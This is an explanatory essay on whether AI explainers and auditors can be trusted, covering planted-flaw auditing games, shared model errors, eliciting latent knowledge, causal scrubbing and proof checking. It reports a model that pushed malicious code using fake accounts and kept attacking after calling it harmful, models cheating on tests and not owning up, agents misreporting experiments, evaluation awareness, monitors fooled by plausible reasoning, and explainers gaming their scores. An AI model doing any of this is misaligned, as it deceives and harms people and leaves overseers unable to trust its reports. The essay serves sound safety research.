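Without the researcher, the agent would have caught only one of the three. It nearly always flagged sabotage in individual transcripts, but these flags got lost in a summary of thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Even the benign versions behaved worse than the Claude model that Anthropic sells. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent's scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign versions had behaved as well as that model.

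The audit relied on the models' actions and written reasoning, so it doesn't show what interpretability would add. Treutlein and colleagues describe open sabotage as a basic case. They expect audits to be much harder when a model makes only small errors that look like honest mistakes, or behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

### Do stronger investigators find more?

These studies rarely varied the investigator's strength, so they offer little evidence that stronger investigators succeed more often. AuditBench used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, for every investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may need less help with their tools. Stronger models might also be better at thinking of the right hypothesis and tracking evidence across thousands of transcripts. But a stronger investigator might gain just as much from talking to the subject, in which case access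 to internals would add no more than it does now.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had several strong models predict whether changes to a prompt would affect behaviour that nobody had planted. They found that none of the models benefited from access to internals.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find because training on a narrow set of examples leaves distinctive traces. In a taboo model, the secret word can be active just before the model answers, even when the prompt is unrelated. An investigator can therefore look for concepts that the prompt doesn't explain. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this strategy fails on natural flaws because something in the prompt usually causes them.

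The training method affects how easy a planted flaw is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models in seven ways. Mixing examples of the flaw into a later stage of a model's normal training, which is more realistic, often made the flaw harder to interpret.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports more mixed results from 163 models with planted medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Three internal tools helped an agent discover the racial bias, but honesty steering made the agent worse at discovering an age bias. A more realistic test model also isn't always harder to audit. Models with the racial bias revealed more about it if they had kept more of their medical knowledge, though models with a gender bias revealed less about it if they had kept more of their conversational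 ability.

Karvonen and colleagues studied open models without planting flaws in them. They ran the models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour and edit the prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were named `a` and `b` instead, it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

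The effect of each edit has been measured, so the right answer is known for a natural flaw. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. Opus predicted no better with any of these tools than it did from reading the conversation alone. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night improving the instructions and settings.

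The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The autoencoder's output explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6 percent of the cases where an edit changed the behaviour.

The researchers gave the investigator a hypothesis to judge, so the study isn't directly comparable to auditing games. Internals might still help an investigator think of a hypothesis, though Karvonen and colleagues doubt that too. They gave Opus descriptions of four behaviours that earlier researchers had explained with autoencoders, including Claude's switches into Russian, and Opus could guess each cause from the description alone. But the study tested only tools that read activations. It didn't allow interventions, which would have come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. All the behaviours also had causes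 that a change to the prompt could reveal, whereas auditors most need internals when no prompt change can reveal the cause.

Anthropic accepts that planted flaws may be unrepresentative, but uses them because it can't measure how much an audit misses without knowing what there was to find. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways. Wang and colleagues suggest making the models more natural by blending their weights with those of the original model:

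blended weights = (1 − *q*) · original weights + *q* · weights after planting

In one model, the bias was about as strong at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1, and became too weak for the tests only at 0.6 and below. As *q* fell, scores for medical accuracy and natural reasoning moved back towards the original model's.

Anthropic also points to real behaviour its agents have found, such as a "spiritual bliss" state in Claude 4. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to scan 11,060 of their investigator's transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted. It found that some subject models finished their answer and then wrote the user's reply too. The researchers traced this to faulty training examples, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. The fault appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts, and the language model found it without access to the models' internals.

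## Why believe the explainer?

Outside auditing games, people have no answer key to check an AI explainer's report against. If people shouldn't trust a model until someone has interpreted it, the same applies to the model that interprets it, and to the model that interprets that one, without end.

This regress already comes up in practice. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied several models at the UK's AI Security Institute after one of them attacked a real software project during a test. The study used Claude Opus 5 to classify the models' responses, although Opus 5 was one of the models under investigation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts from the company's own tests and training. Claude found the four serious incidents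 Anthropic already knew about, and no others as bad. That is encouraging, but a reviewer that catches half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen.

A good track record could also be a reason to trust an explainer, even if nobody has interpreted it. People rely on pocket calculators without studying the circuits because calculators have given the right answers to sums that people can do themselves. A track record can stop the regress, but only for questions similar to the ones in the record. People most need an AI explainer for questions they can't answer themselves, and an explainer with a good record could still mislead them on those.

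### Fluent mistakes

Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely said that it added numbers by carrying the 1. A reader couldn't tell from the explanation that it was false, because carrying the 1 is a valid way to add. Without seeing the network, a reader can judge whether an explanation is clear and consistent, but not whether it matches what the network does.

Judging explanations by how well they read does little to identify the true ones if most false ones read well too. Suppose, hypothetically, that 600 of an explainer's 1,000 explanations are true, and that 95 percent of the true ones and 90 percent of the false ones read well. Then 570 true and 360 false explanations read well, so an explanation that reads well is true 61 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for all explanations. If people instead used a test that 95 percent of true explanations and only 20 percent of false ones pass, an explanation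 that passed would be true 88 percent of the time.

The AISI investigation has real examples of bad reasoning that reads well. Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that attacked the software project, often claimed that the project's maintainer was simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a real programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. They could recognise these as invalid because they knew the facts of the case.

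All 15 mistakes supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Random mistakes would have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, though they call their evidence for this indirect. If they are right, an explainer trained to produce finished explanations might be too quick to conclude that it has found the mechanism.

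This kind of reasoning can also mislead other AI systems. In one of Anthropic's incidents, its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's written reasoning justified it.

Honest mistakes may become rarer as models improve. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. Fewer mistakes would make the average explanation more reliable, but readers still couldn't tell which ones were false.

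### Errors that models share

An obvious remedy is to ask a second model, which works well if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, it counts how often they chose the same wrong answer.

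| Set of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so people would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. And if the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that give the right one will seem to share an error. But these effects can't easily explain why models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more than others did. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

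Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes account of how confident each model is. For each question, they calculate the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, *c*_obs. They compare it with *c*_exp, the agreement expected from two models that are equally accurate but err independently:

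κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Suppose two models each put an average probability of 0.8 on the right answer, and every question has five options. Independent models would agree on the right answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and on one of the four wrong answers with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 4 = 0.01, so the expected agreement *c*_exp is 0.65. If the observed agreement is 0.79, κ is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.4. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

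The researchers then had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity (κ). For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B only 67 percent, although Llama was more accurate than the smaller Qwen model on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51 percent to 41. Part of the correlation is because better models tend to resemble good judges, but it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

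This bias was generally weaker in the larger judges, which supports the bootstrapping argument. But more capable models also made more similar mistakes, which counts against it. Goel and colleagues found this pattern among 130 models, even though they compared only models from different developers.

To see the effect of shared errors, suppose two explainers each describe the same 100 components and get 10 wrong. People accept a description when both explainers give it. For simplicity, assume that whenever both are wrong about a component, they give the same wrong description.

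| | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Accepted descriptions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 81 | 1 | 18 | 1.2% |
| Eight errors in common | 88 | 8 | 4 | 8.3% |

Suppose one explainer is wrong 10 percent of the time. Adding a second explainer whose errors are independent cuts that to about 1 percent, but adding one that shares most of the first explainer's errors cuts it only to 8 percent. More explainers with the same blind spot wouldn't help, because they would all accept the remaining mistakes.

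Neither study tested explanations of a network's internals. A free-text explanation can be wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two explainers may be less likely to give the same wrong explanation by chance. But they were trained on the same research. In the circuit experiments by Haklay and colleagues, both the agent and the model that judged its work had memorized parts of the published answer. If that answer had been wrong, the two could have agreed on the same mistake.

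### Reporting the truth or predicting the reader

An explainer could also know the right answer and give a different one because people are more likely to accept it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how training could produce this behavior without anyone intending it.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it. Because the AI predicted the video correctly, it probably represents the tampering internally. People would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

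To make that possible, researchers add a component called a reporter, which uses the AI's internal computation to answer questions. They train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. This training could produce either of two very different reporters. A *direct translator* finds what the AI represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that instead.

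| Is the diamond still there? | Diamond is safe | Theft is visible | Theft is hidden by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Yes | No | No |
| Human simulator | Yes | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like those in the first two columns, where both reporters give the same answers, so they provide no reason to prefer the direct translator. If people make mistakes, the data favour the human simulator. Suppose a trick leads people to mislabel 20 of 1,000 cases. Training would penalise the direct translator for answering those 20 correctly, while a perfect human simulator would copy all 20 mistakes and receive no penalty.

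The same problem affects an explainer that learns from people's ratings. Raters who see two accounts of how a model adds numbers may well prefer the familiar one about carrying the 1. An explainer that predicts their preferences would then score higher than one that describes the real computation.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to collect better data. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then supplies the true labels. This penalises a reporter that imitates the fooled observers. But a reporter could imitate an observer careful enough to check for every trick a person might think of. That reporter would do as well as the direct translator in training and still miss tricks that depend on facts no person knows.

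AI assistants could teach people those facts, but the assistants may be untrustworthy too, so the regress returns. Even when they assume the assistants are honest, Christiano and colleagues find that teaching people everything the vault's AI has learned might take much more computing power than training that AI did.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes a worst-case argument. It seeks a method that works whatever the AI is like inside, so a single plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal. It doesn't estimate how often training would produce a human simulator, and it treats an honest reporter as a plausible outcome at first sight, since the AI already has the information.

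Some experimental evidence suggests that the information is recoverable. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the correct answer even when the model's output was false. But the researchers could check the classifiers because they knew the answers to all the questions, while Christiano and colleagues are concerned with questions for which nobody can check the classifier's answer.

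### How honest are current models?

A human simulator can mislead people without any plan to do so. Researchers have also demonstrated deliberate deception by language models in experiments.

The clearest recent evidence comes from AISI's test of Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model had to retrieve protected data from a small network. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The code wasn't accepted, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

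AISI had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, also reports that faulty instructions ruled out the intended solution, which made the task very hard or impossible to complete within the rules. These unusual conditions don't excuse the fake accounts, but they make the incident a poor guide to how often a model would deceive people in ordinary interpretability work.

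AISI's follow-up experiments are more relevant to explainers. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in simulation and added statements to Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work. These statements indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 additions. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often continued an attack that they said, when asked, would cause harm.

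The size of this gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an explainer by interviewing it. A model can answer a short question correctly but behave differently during a long task, such as interpreting a large model.

Models don't always admit to breaking rules afterwards either. In earlier AISI tests of five models, with 475 runs each, every model took forbidden shortcuts, at rates from 7.8 to 14.1 percent. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when testers asked the models about this afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time.

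Other evidence is more reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed case, although two of the models often refused the work. In replays of the July incident, newer Claude models began the attack much less often than Mythos 5. But the newer models were more likely to suspect they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

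### What the safeguards cost

Using a weaker explainer can limit the risk, because people have studied it for longer and it probably lacks the skill to deceive them, but it will also understand less. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. A weak explainer could likewise reject a true account of a stronger model because it can't understand the account.

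A weaker model can still help train a stronger one. In another experiment by Goel and colleagues, larger models learned from labels from smaller models trained specially for the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, above the smaller models' 79.2 percent. They gained most on tasks where their mistakes differed most from those of the smaller models.

That is a reason to use explainers of different origin, but a different developer's model is only partly independent. In the HuggingFace data, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Two otherwise average models with neither in common still agreed about 40 percent of the time. An outside explainer may do more to protect against a hidden goal, since two companies are unlikely to train the same one into their models by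 accident. However, a company would have to give the outside model access to weights or activations that it normally keeps secret, and might have to train the model to read them.

Developers can also keep the explainer's task narrow, for instance by asking it only which word the subject model will produce after an intervention, which leaves little room for persuasive prose. But people have to know which questions to ask, and somebody must combine thousands of small answers into an account of the whole model. If another AI does that, it could leave out the answers that matter.

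Tests with known answers give an explainer a track record like the calculator's. If it answers 100 test questions correctly, its true error rate is probably below 3 percent, because an explainer with that error rate would get all 100 right only about one time in 20. The estimate applies only to questions like those in the test. The most useful questions are those whose expected answer is wrong, because an explainer that merely predicts what people believe will get them wrong. These questions take a lot of work to produce, since researchers have to build a network with a known mechanism or establish the answer by experiment.

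The explainer may also behave better because it recognises the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's estimate that awareness of being tested shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 percent for Opus 5. To produce these figures, an investigator examines the model's internals and a judge model scores the findings, so the figures also depend on believing an AI.

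## What do experiments on an explanation establish?

When people can test an AI explainer's claim on the subject model, they don't have to trust the explainer. If an explainer reports that one attention head carries the name of the city in "Paris is the capital of", they can replace that head's output with its output from the same prompt about Rome and see whether the answer changes to "Italy". The explainer has no control over the result. Simulation scores for neuron labels and the weight-swapping measure for groups of attention heads also test explanations against the subject model.

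### Conditions for a trustworthy test

A test can replace trust in the explainer only if the explanation predicts something that could turn out false. Almost any result is compatible with "this head helps with geography", but "the answer will change to Italy" is false if the model gives any other answer.

People also have to fix the test in advance. Suppose a false explanation has a 5 percent chance of passing any one test by luck. If the explainer can try 20 independent tests, the explanation has a 64 percent chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the explainer can then report only a test that it passed.

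Bai and colleagues found that agents sometimes misreport their own experiments, so something other than the explainer should run the test and read the result. Ordinary software can do this, which avoids having to trust a second AI.

Finally, testing an explanation has to take less work than finding it did, especially less of people's time. Otherwise, the shortage of human labour will limit how many explanations can be checked. Patching an attention head takes a few runs of the subject model, while finding the right head may mean searching through hundreds.

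### Causal scrubbing

A single patch tests one claim. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a way to test a whole explanation at once and score it with one number. The method converts the explanation into a set of swaps that should make no difference if the explanation is correct, then makes all of them.

For example, a small network might receive three numbers and have to determine whether the first or the second is above 3. According to the explanation, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, component D combines their results, and component C and the third number don't matter.

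1. Draw the explanation as a diagram and match each step in it to a part of the network.
2. Pick an input at random, such as (5, 6, 7).
3. For each part that matters, pick another input that should give it the same value. For A, (8, 0, 4) will do, because 5 and 8 are both above 3. Use A's activation from that input instead.
4. For each part that shouldn't matter, such as C, use the activation from any random input.
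5. Apply these rules from the output back to the input, so that the replacement for D is itself built from replacements for A, B and C.
6. Record the network's loss, which measures how bad its predictions are, and average it over many inputs.

If A only checks whether the first number is above 3, replacing 5 with 8 changes nothing. If A also passes on the exact number and the network uses it, the predictions get worse. The score compares the loss after the swaps with two reference points, the loss of the intact network and its loss when the correct answers are randomly shuffled:

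recovered performance = (*L*_shuffled − *L*_swapped) / (*L*_shuffled − *L*_intact)

Redwood's researchers applied the method to a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of brackets is balanced (for example, "(())" is balanced but "())(" is not). They thought two attention heads check whether the sequence starts with "(" and has equal numbers of each bracket, while a third checks whether the nesting depth ever falls below zero. The intact network had a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling the answers raised it to 4.30, and the swaps for their most detailed explanation raised it to 1.22. The explanation recovered (4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or about 72 percent, of the difference in loss between the shuffled and intact cases.

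That score depends on an easy reference point, because a very confident network has a huge loss when its answers are shuffled. About 26 percent of the sequences were balanced, so a program that ignored the brackets and gave every sequence a 26 percent chance would have a loss of only 0.573. Measured against that program, the same explanation would score −113 percent. The researchers still considered the explanation meaningful, because they expected that correcting the swapped network's overconfidence would improve its loss a lot. But in a comment on the Redwood Research post, one of them later regretted having thought that they knew how to interpret these numbers.

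The scores are more useful for comparing explanations of the same behaviour. A simpler version of the bracket explanation, without the check for an opening "(", recovered 88 percent. Adding the check raised the score to 93 percent, though it was not possible to tell from the first score what was missing.

The method also showed that a well-known explanation was seriously incomplete. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever followed it. In a two-layer model, the simple account of how they do this recovered only 35 percent. The researchers raised this to 86 percent by adding more routes for information, such as letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one. But *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* notes that the resulting hypotheses are not fully specific or fully understandable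 to people.

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tests the method on small programs whose workings are known. One program adds four digits in a fixed order. The paper tests an explanation for each of the 24 possible orders, and the more of the order an explanation gets wrong, the higher the loss. This is good evidence that the loss can track accuracy, at least when the program is simple and never makes mistakes.

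Larger explanations are harder to test because they require more computation, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the explanation. Redwood's test of its most detailed account of the bracket network combined activations from up to 51 inputs in one run.

### Interchange interventions

In causal scrubbing, researchers swap activations that should be equivalent according to the explanation and check whether anything changes. They can also swap activations that should differ and predict what the change will be. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a mathematical framework for this. Roughly, a simple algorithm is a faithful abstraction of a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

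An interchange intervention tests whether part of a network plays the role that an explanation gives it. Suppose the three-number network receives (5, 1, 7) and answers "yes" because the first number is above 3. A researcher replaces A's activation with the one from (2, 0, 4), where the first number is not above 3, and makes the same replacement in the algorithm. Both of the algorithm's checks now give "no", so it answers "no". If the network still answers "yes", the explanation of A is wrong or incomplete. The patch from Rome to Paris is also an interchange intervention. It tests an algorithm that identifies the city and then looks up its country.

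Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs where network and algorithm give the same output) / (pairs tested)

Geiger and colleagues show that causal scrubbing, activation patching and several other methods fit into the same framework. They are optimistic that explanations of a network can be tested strictly, because researchers can measure and change every part of it exactly, which they can't do with a brain or an economy.

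Someone still has to suggest an algorithm and where in the network to look for it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, since researchers who test the wrong suggestions may miss the structure that is there. Under the bootstrapping argument, AI explainers can address this by supplying many suggestions, and one that passes the test is no less credible because it came from an untrusted model.

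### Many explanations can pass

An explanation that passes an experiment may not be the only one that would pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "either but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network has only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could search it almost exhaustively for explanations with perfect scores.

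They searched for explanations in two ways. Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits that each reproduced its behaviour without the rest of the network. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to locate one or the other in the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another, because they describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

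As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

It's unclear how far this applies to language models. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer valid explanations, so spare capacity may be part of the reason the others had more. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each.

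If several explanations pass the same tests, that needn't matter as long as they all make the same predictions about everything people care about. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where two formulations posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. But it matters a great deal if one of the passing explanations includes a mechanism for deceiving people and another doesn't.

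Choosing the simplest explanation helps only a little. It can remove parts that do nothing, which some published circuits contain. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested six circuits and found that removing 20 percent of the connections from two of them made little difference to how well they matched the model. But simplicity can favour the wrong explanation, as a small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows.

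In the example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. If researchers delete everything outside the proposed circuit, "A alone", "B alone" and "both" all reproduce the output perfectly. The simplest explanations are "A alone" and "B alone", but both are incomplete, and there is no reason to prefer one over the other. If researchers instead set A to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, but "B alone" predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way, which leaves only "both".

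More varied interventions can therefore narrow down the explanations. The right interventions were obvious here, but in a large network nobody knows beforehand which ones will distinguish between the explanations. AI explainers might help by proposing rival explanations and looking for an experiment for which those explanations would predict different results.

### Comparing with a network that knows nothing

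The salmon in that paper's title comes from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They ran a standard analysis but deliberately left out a correction for running many tests at once, and some spots in the fish's brain seemed to respond. If an analysis tests 1,000 spots and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 50 will appear to respond even if none do.

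Interpretability has a similar problem, because some methods find features with plausible labels even in networks with random weights, as Heap and colleagues showed. The paper recommends running the same method on many randomised copies of the network and computing

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network's score, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. A low *p* means a random network would rarely score this well.

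Comparing a trained model with random copies can change the conclusion. The paper trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but their performance on each layer of the trained model was not statistically distinguishable from their performance on the same layer in 100 random copies. As in the experiment by Heap and colleagues, random layers still preserve information about the words, so a probe can learn to associate "awful" with negative reviews.

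Other findings hold up when trained layers are compared with randomised ones. Probes on a small model, Pythia-160M, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Much of this information was present before the first layer, but the trained model's final layers clearly retained more of it than randomised layers did.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls comparison with a random network a low bar. Passing it shows that training made a difference, but not that the explanation describes that difference correctly. The paper also asks researchers to report how uncertain their result is and which rival explanations they haven't ruled out.

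### Inputs nobody tested and parts nobody explained

An explanation can pass every test and still fail on a new kind of input. In an example from *Practical pitfalls*, a program checks whether 1/*x* is less than 1/*y*, but the explanation is that it checks whether *x* is greater than *y*. The two checks always agree for the digits 1 to 9, so the explanation passes when tested on those digits. But they disagree if *x* is −2 and *y* is 3, because −1/2 is less than 1/3 but −2 isn't greater than 3.

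The usual remedy is to hold back some inputs until the explanation is final. That catches an explanation fitted too closely to the original examples, but held-out digits from 1 to 9 would not have exposed this mistake. Someone has to search for inputs on which the explanation fails, including kinds of input missing from the original data. AI models could do much of this searching, and they wouldn't need to be trustworthy, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the subject model on it.

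An explanation can also leave out something important. In the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, some heads make the right answer less likely. Redwood Research points out that an explanation that ignores such heads can score too well, because the swaps disrupt them, which improves the predictions and offsets losses caused by other gaps in the explanation.

Reporting the unexplained share is a partial answer. For the bracket network it was 28 percent, by the more generous reference point. But an average can hide the cases that matter most. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000, an explanation that covers only its good behaviour could account for 99.9 percent of its answers. Reporting the share separately for different kinds of prompt, along with the worst cases, would be more informative.

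### Explainers that learn to pass

An explainer trained against a test may learn to exploit the test's flaws instead of finding better explanations. "Causal Scrubbing" gives an example in which a model has to answer yes-or-no questions far beyond its ability, but can say "I don't know" for 0 points.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mode | 2 | −1 |
| Hard mode | 10 | −20 |

The model's best strategy is to guess in easy mode and say "I don't know" in hard mode, so it averages 0 in hard mode. One false explanation is that the model gives the correct answer in hard mode. If the correct answer to a hard question is "yes", this explanation allows a swap with any easy question on which the model guessed "yes". Half of the swaps are of this kind, and each earns 10 points. The model's average in hard mode therefore rises from 0 to 5, although the correct answers came from the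 explanation rather than the model.

A score that is too high is suspicious, but an explainer could combine this trick with a claim that lowers performance elsewhere, so that the average comes out right. *Practical pitfalls* found that such cancellation can happen without intent to cheat, mainly when the subject model makes many mistakes.

The best reply is to let an opponent choose, from the swaps that an explanation permits, the ones that make it look worst, instead of averaging over all of them. In the example, an opponent would swap hard questions only with other hard questions, and the model's average would return to 0. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* predicts that this change would fix its main examples, but warns that a worst case gives less information about how wrong an explanation is.

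Developers can also hold back a different kind of test. One of the researchers who developed causal scrubbing suggests using its score to search for explanations, then judging them by whether they help with a separate task, such as constructing inputs that make the subject model fail. An explainer that has only learned to exploit the score should do badly on that task. But if developers keep selecting explainers that do well on the held-back test, they will gradually optimize for it too.

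### Proving that something is absent

A single good experiment can show that a mechanism is present. If adding a direction to a model's activations reliably makes it write in Portuguese, the model has some mechanism for Portuguese. Showing that a model has no hidden goal is much harder, because the claim covers every input and every form a goal could take inside the network.

Testing more prompts is a slow way to find a hidden goal. If the goal affects one prompt in a million, 100,000 random prompts have only about a 10 percent chance of including one it affects. Looking inside the model can help, since a goal might leave traces before anything triggers it, but researchers have to know what traces to look for. Removing a suspicious feature and seeing no change doesn't rule out a hidden goal, because the model may have a backup or the feature may be inactive on the inputs tested.

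A clean result is more reassuring if the audit would usually find a hidden goal when a model has one. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden goal and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 80 percent of hidden goals, a model that passes still has about a 2 percent chance of having one. If it detects only 20 percent, the chance is about 8 percent, only slightly lower than the 10 percent before the audit. Auditing games can measure the detection rate only for planted goals.

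An explainer could try to rule out a hidden goal by accounting for everything the model does. Nobody has come close to this for a large model. Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, doubts that very faithful explanations are feasible for any model beyond toy size, and says Redwood gave up interpretability research partly because of the method's poor scores.

Even an explanation with a perfect score could miss part of what the model does. *Practical pitfalls* warns that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it". Suppose an explanation describes one component as "decides to follow the user's instructions". The component might instead compute "follow the user's instructions unless nobody is watching". If the model believed someone was watching in every test, the two descriptions would pass equally well. A more detailed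 explanation rules out more of these alternatives, but there is more of it to check.

Experiments can support a limited claim, for example that auditors who find most planted goals found none in this model on a certain range of inputs. Extending that claim to every input would take a proof.

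## Can an explanation be turned into a proof?

An experiment covers only the inputs tested, but a proof can cover every possible input. A proof also requires very little trust in its author, because a small program can check every step. Researchers have turned explanations of a few toy networks into proofs of how well those networks perform. AI can now write enormous proofs in days, but that may not be enough for large networks, because a short proof may not exist and nobody knows how to state the most important claims formally.

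### A checker that ignores the author

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof spells out every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A computer normally checks the proof because it has so many steps. In Lean, the most popular program for this among mathematicians, a component called the kernel accepts a proof of a statement only if each step follows from the rules. If an AI writes the proof, people don't have to trust its methods or motives, but they still have to trust the kernel, the axioms and their own reading of the statement.

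The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *N* with 3*N* + 1. Both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs and the false proof exploited both. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the bug report.

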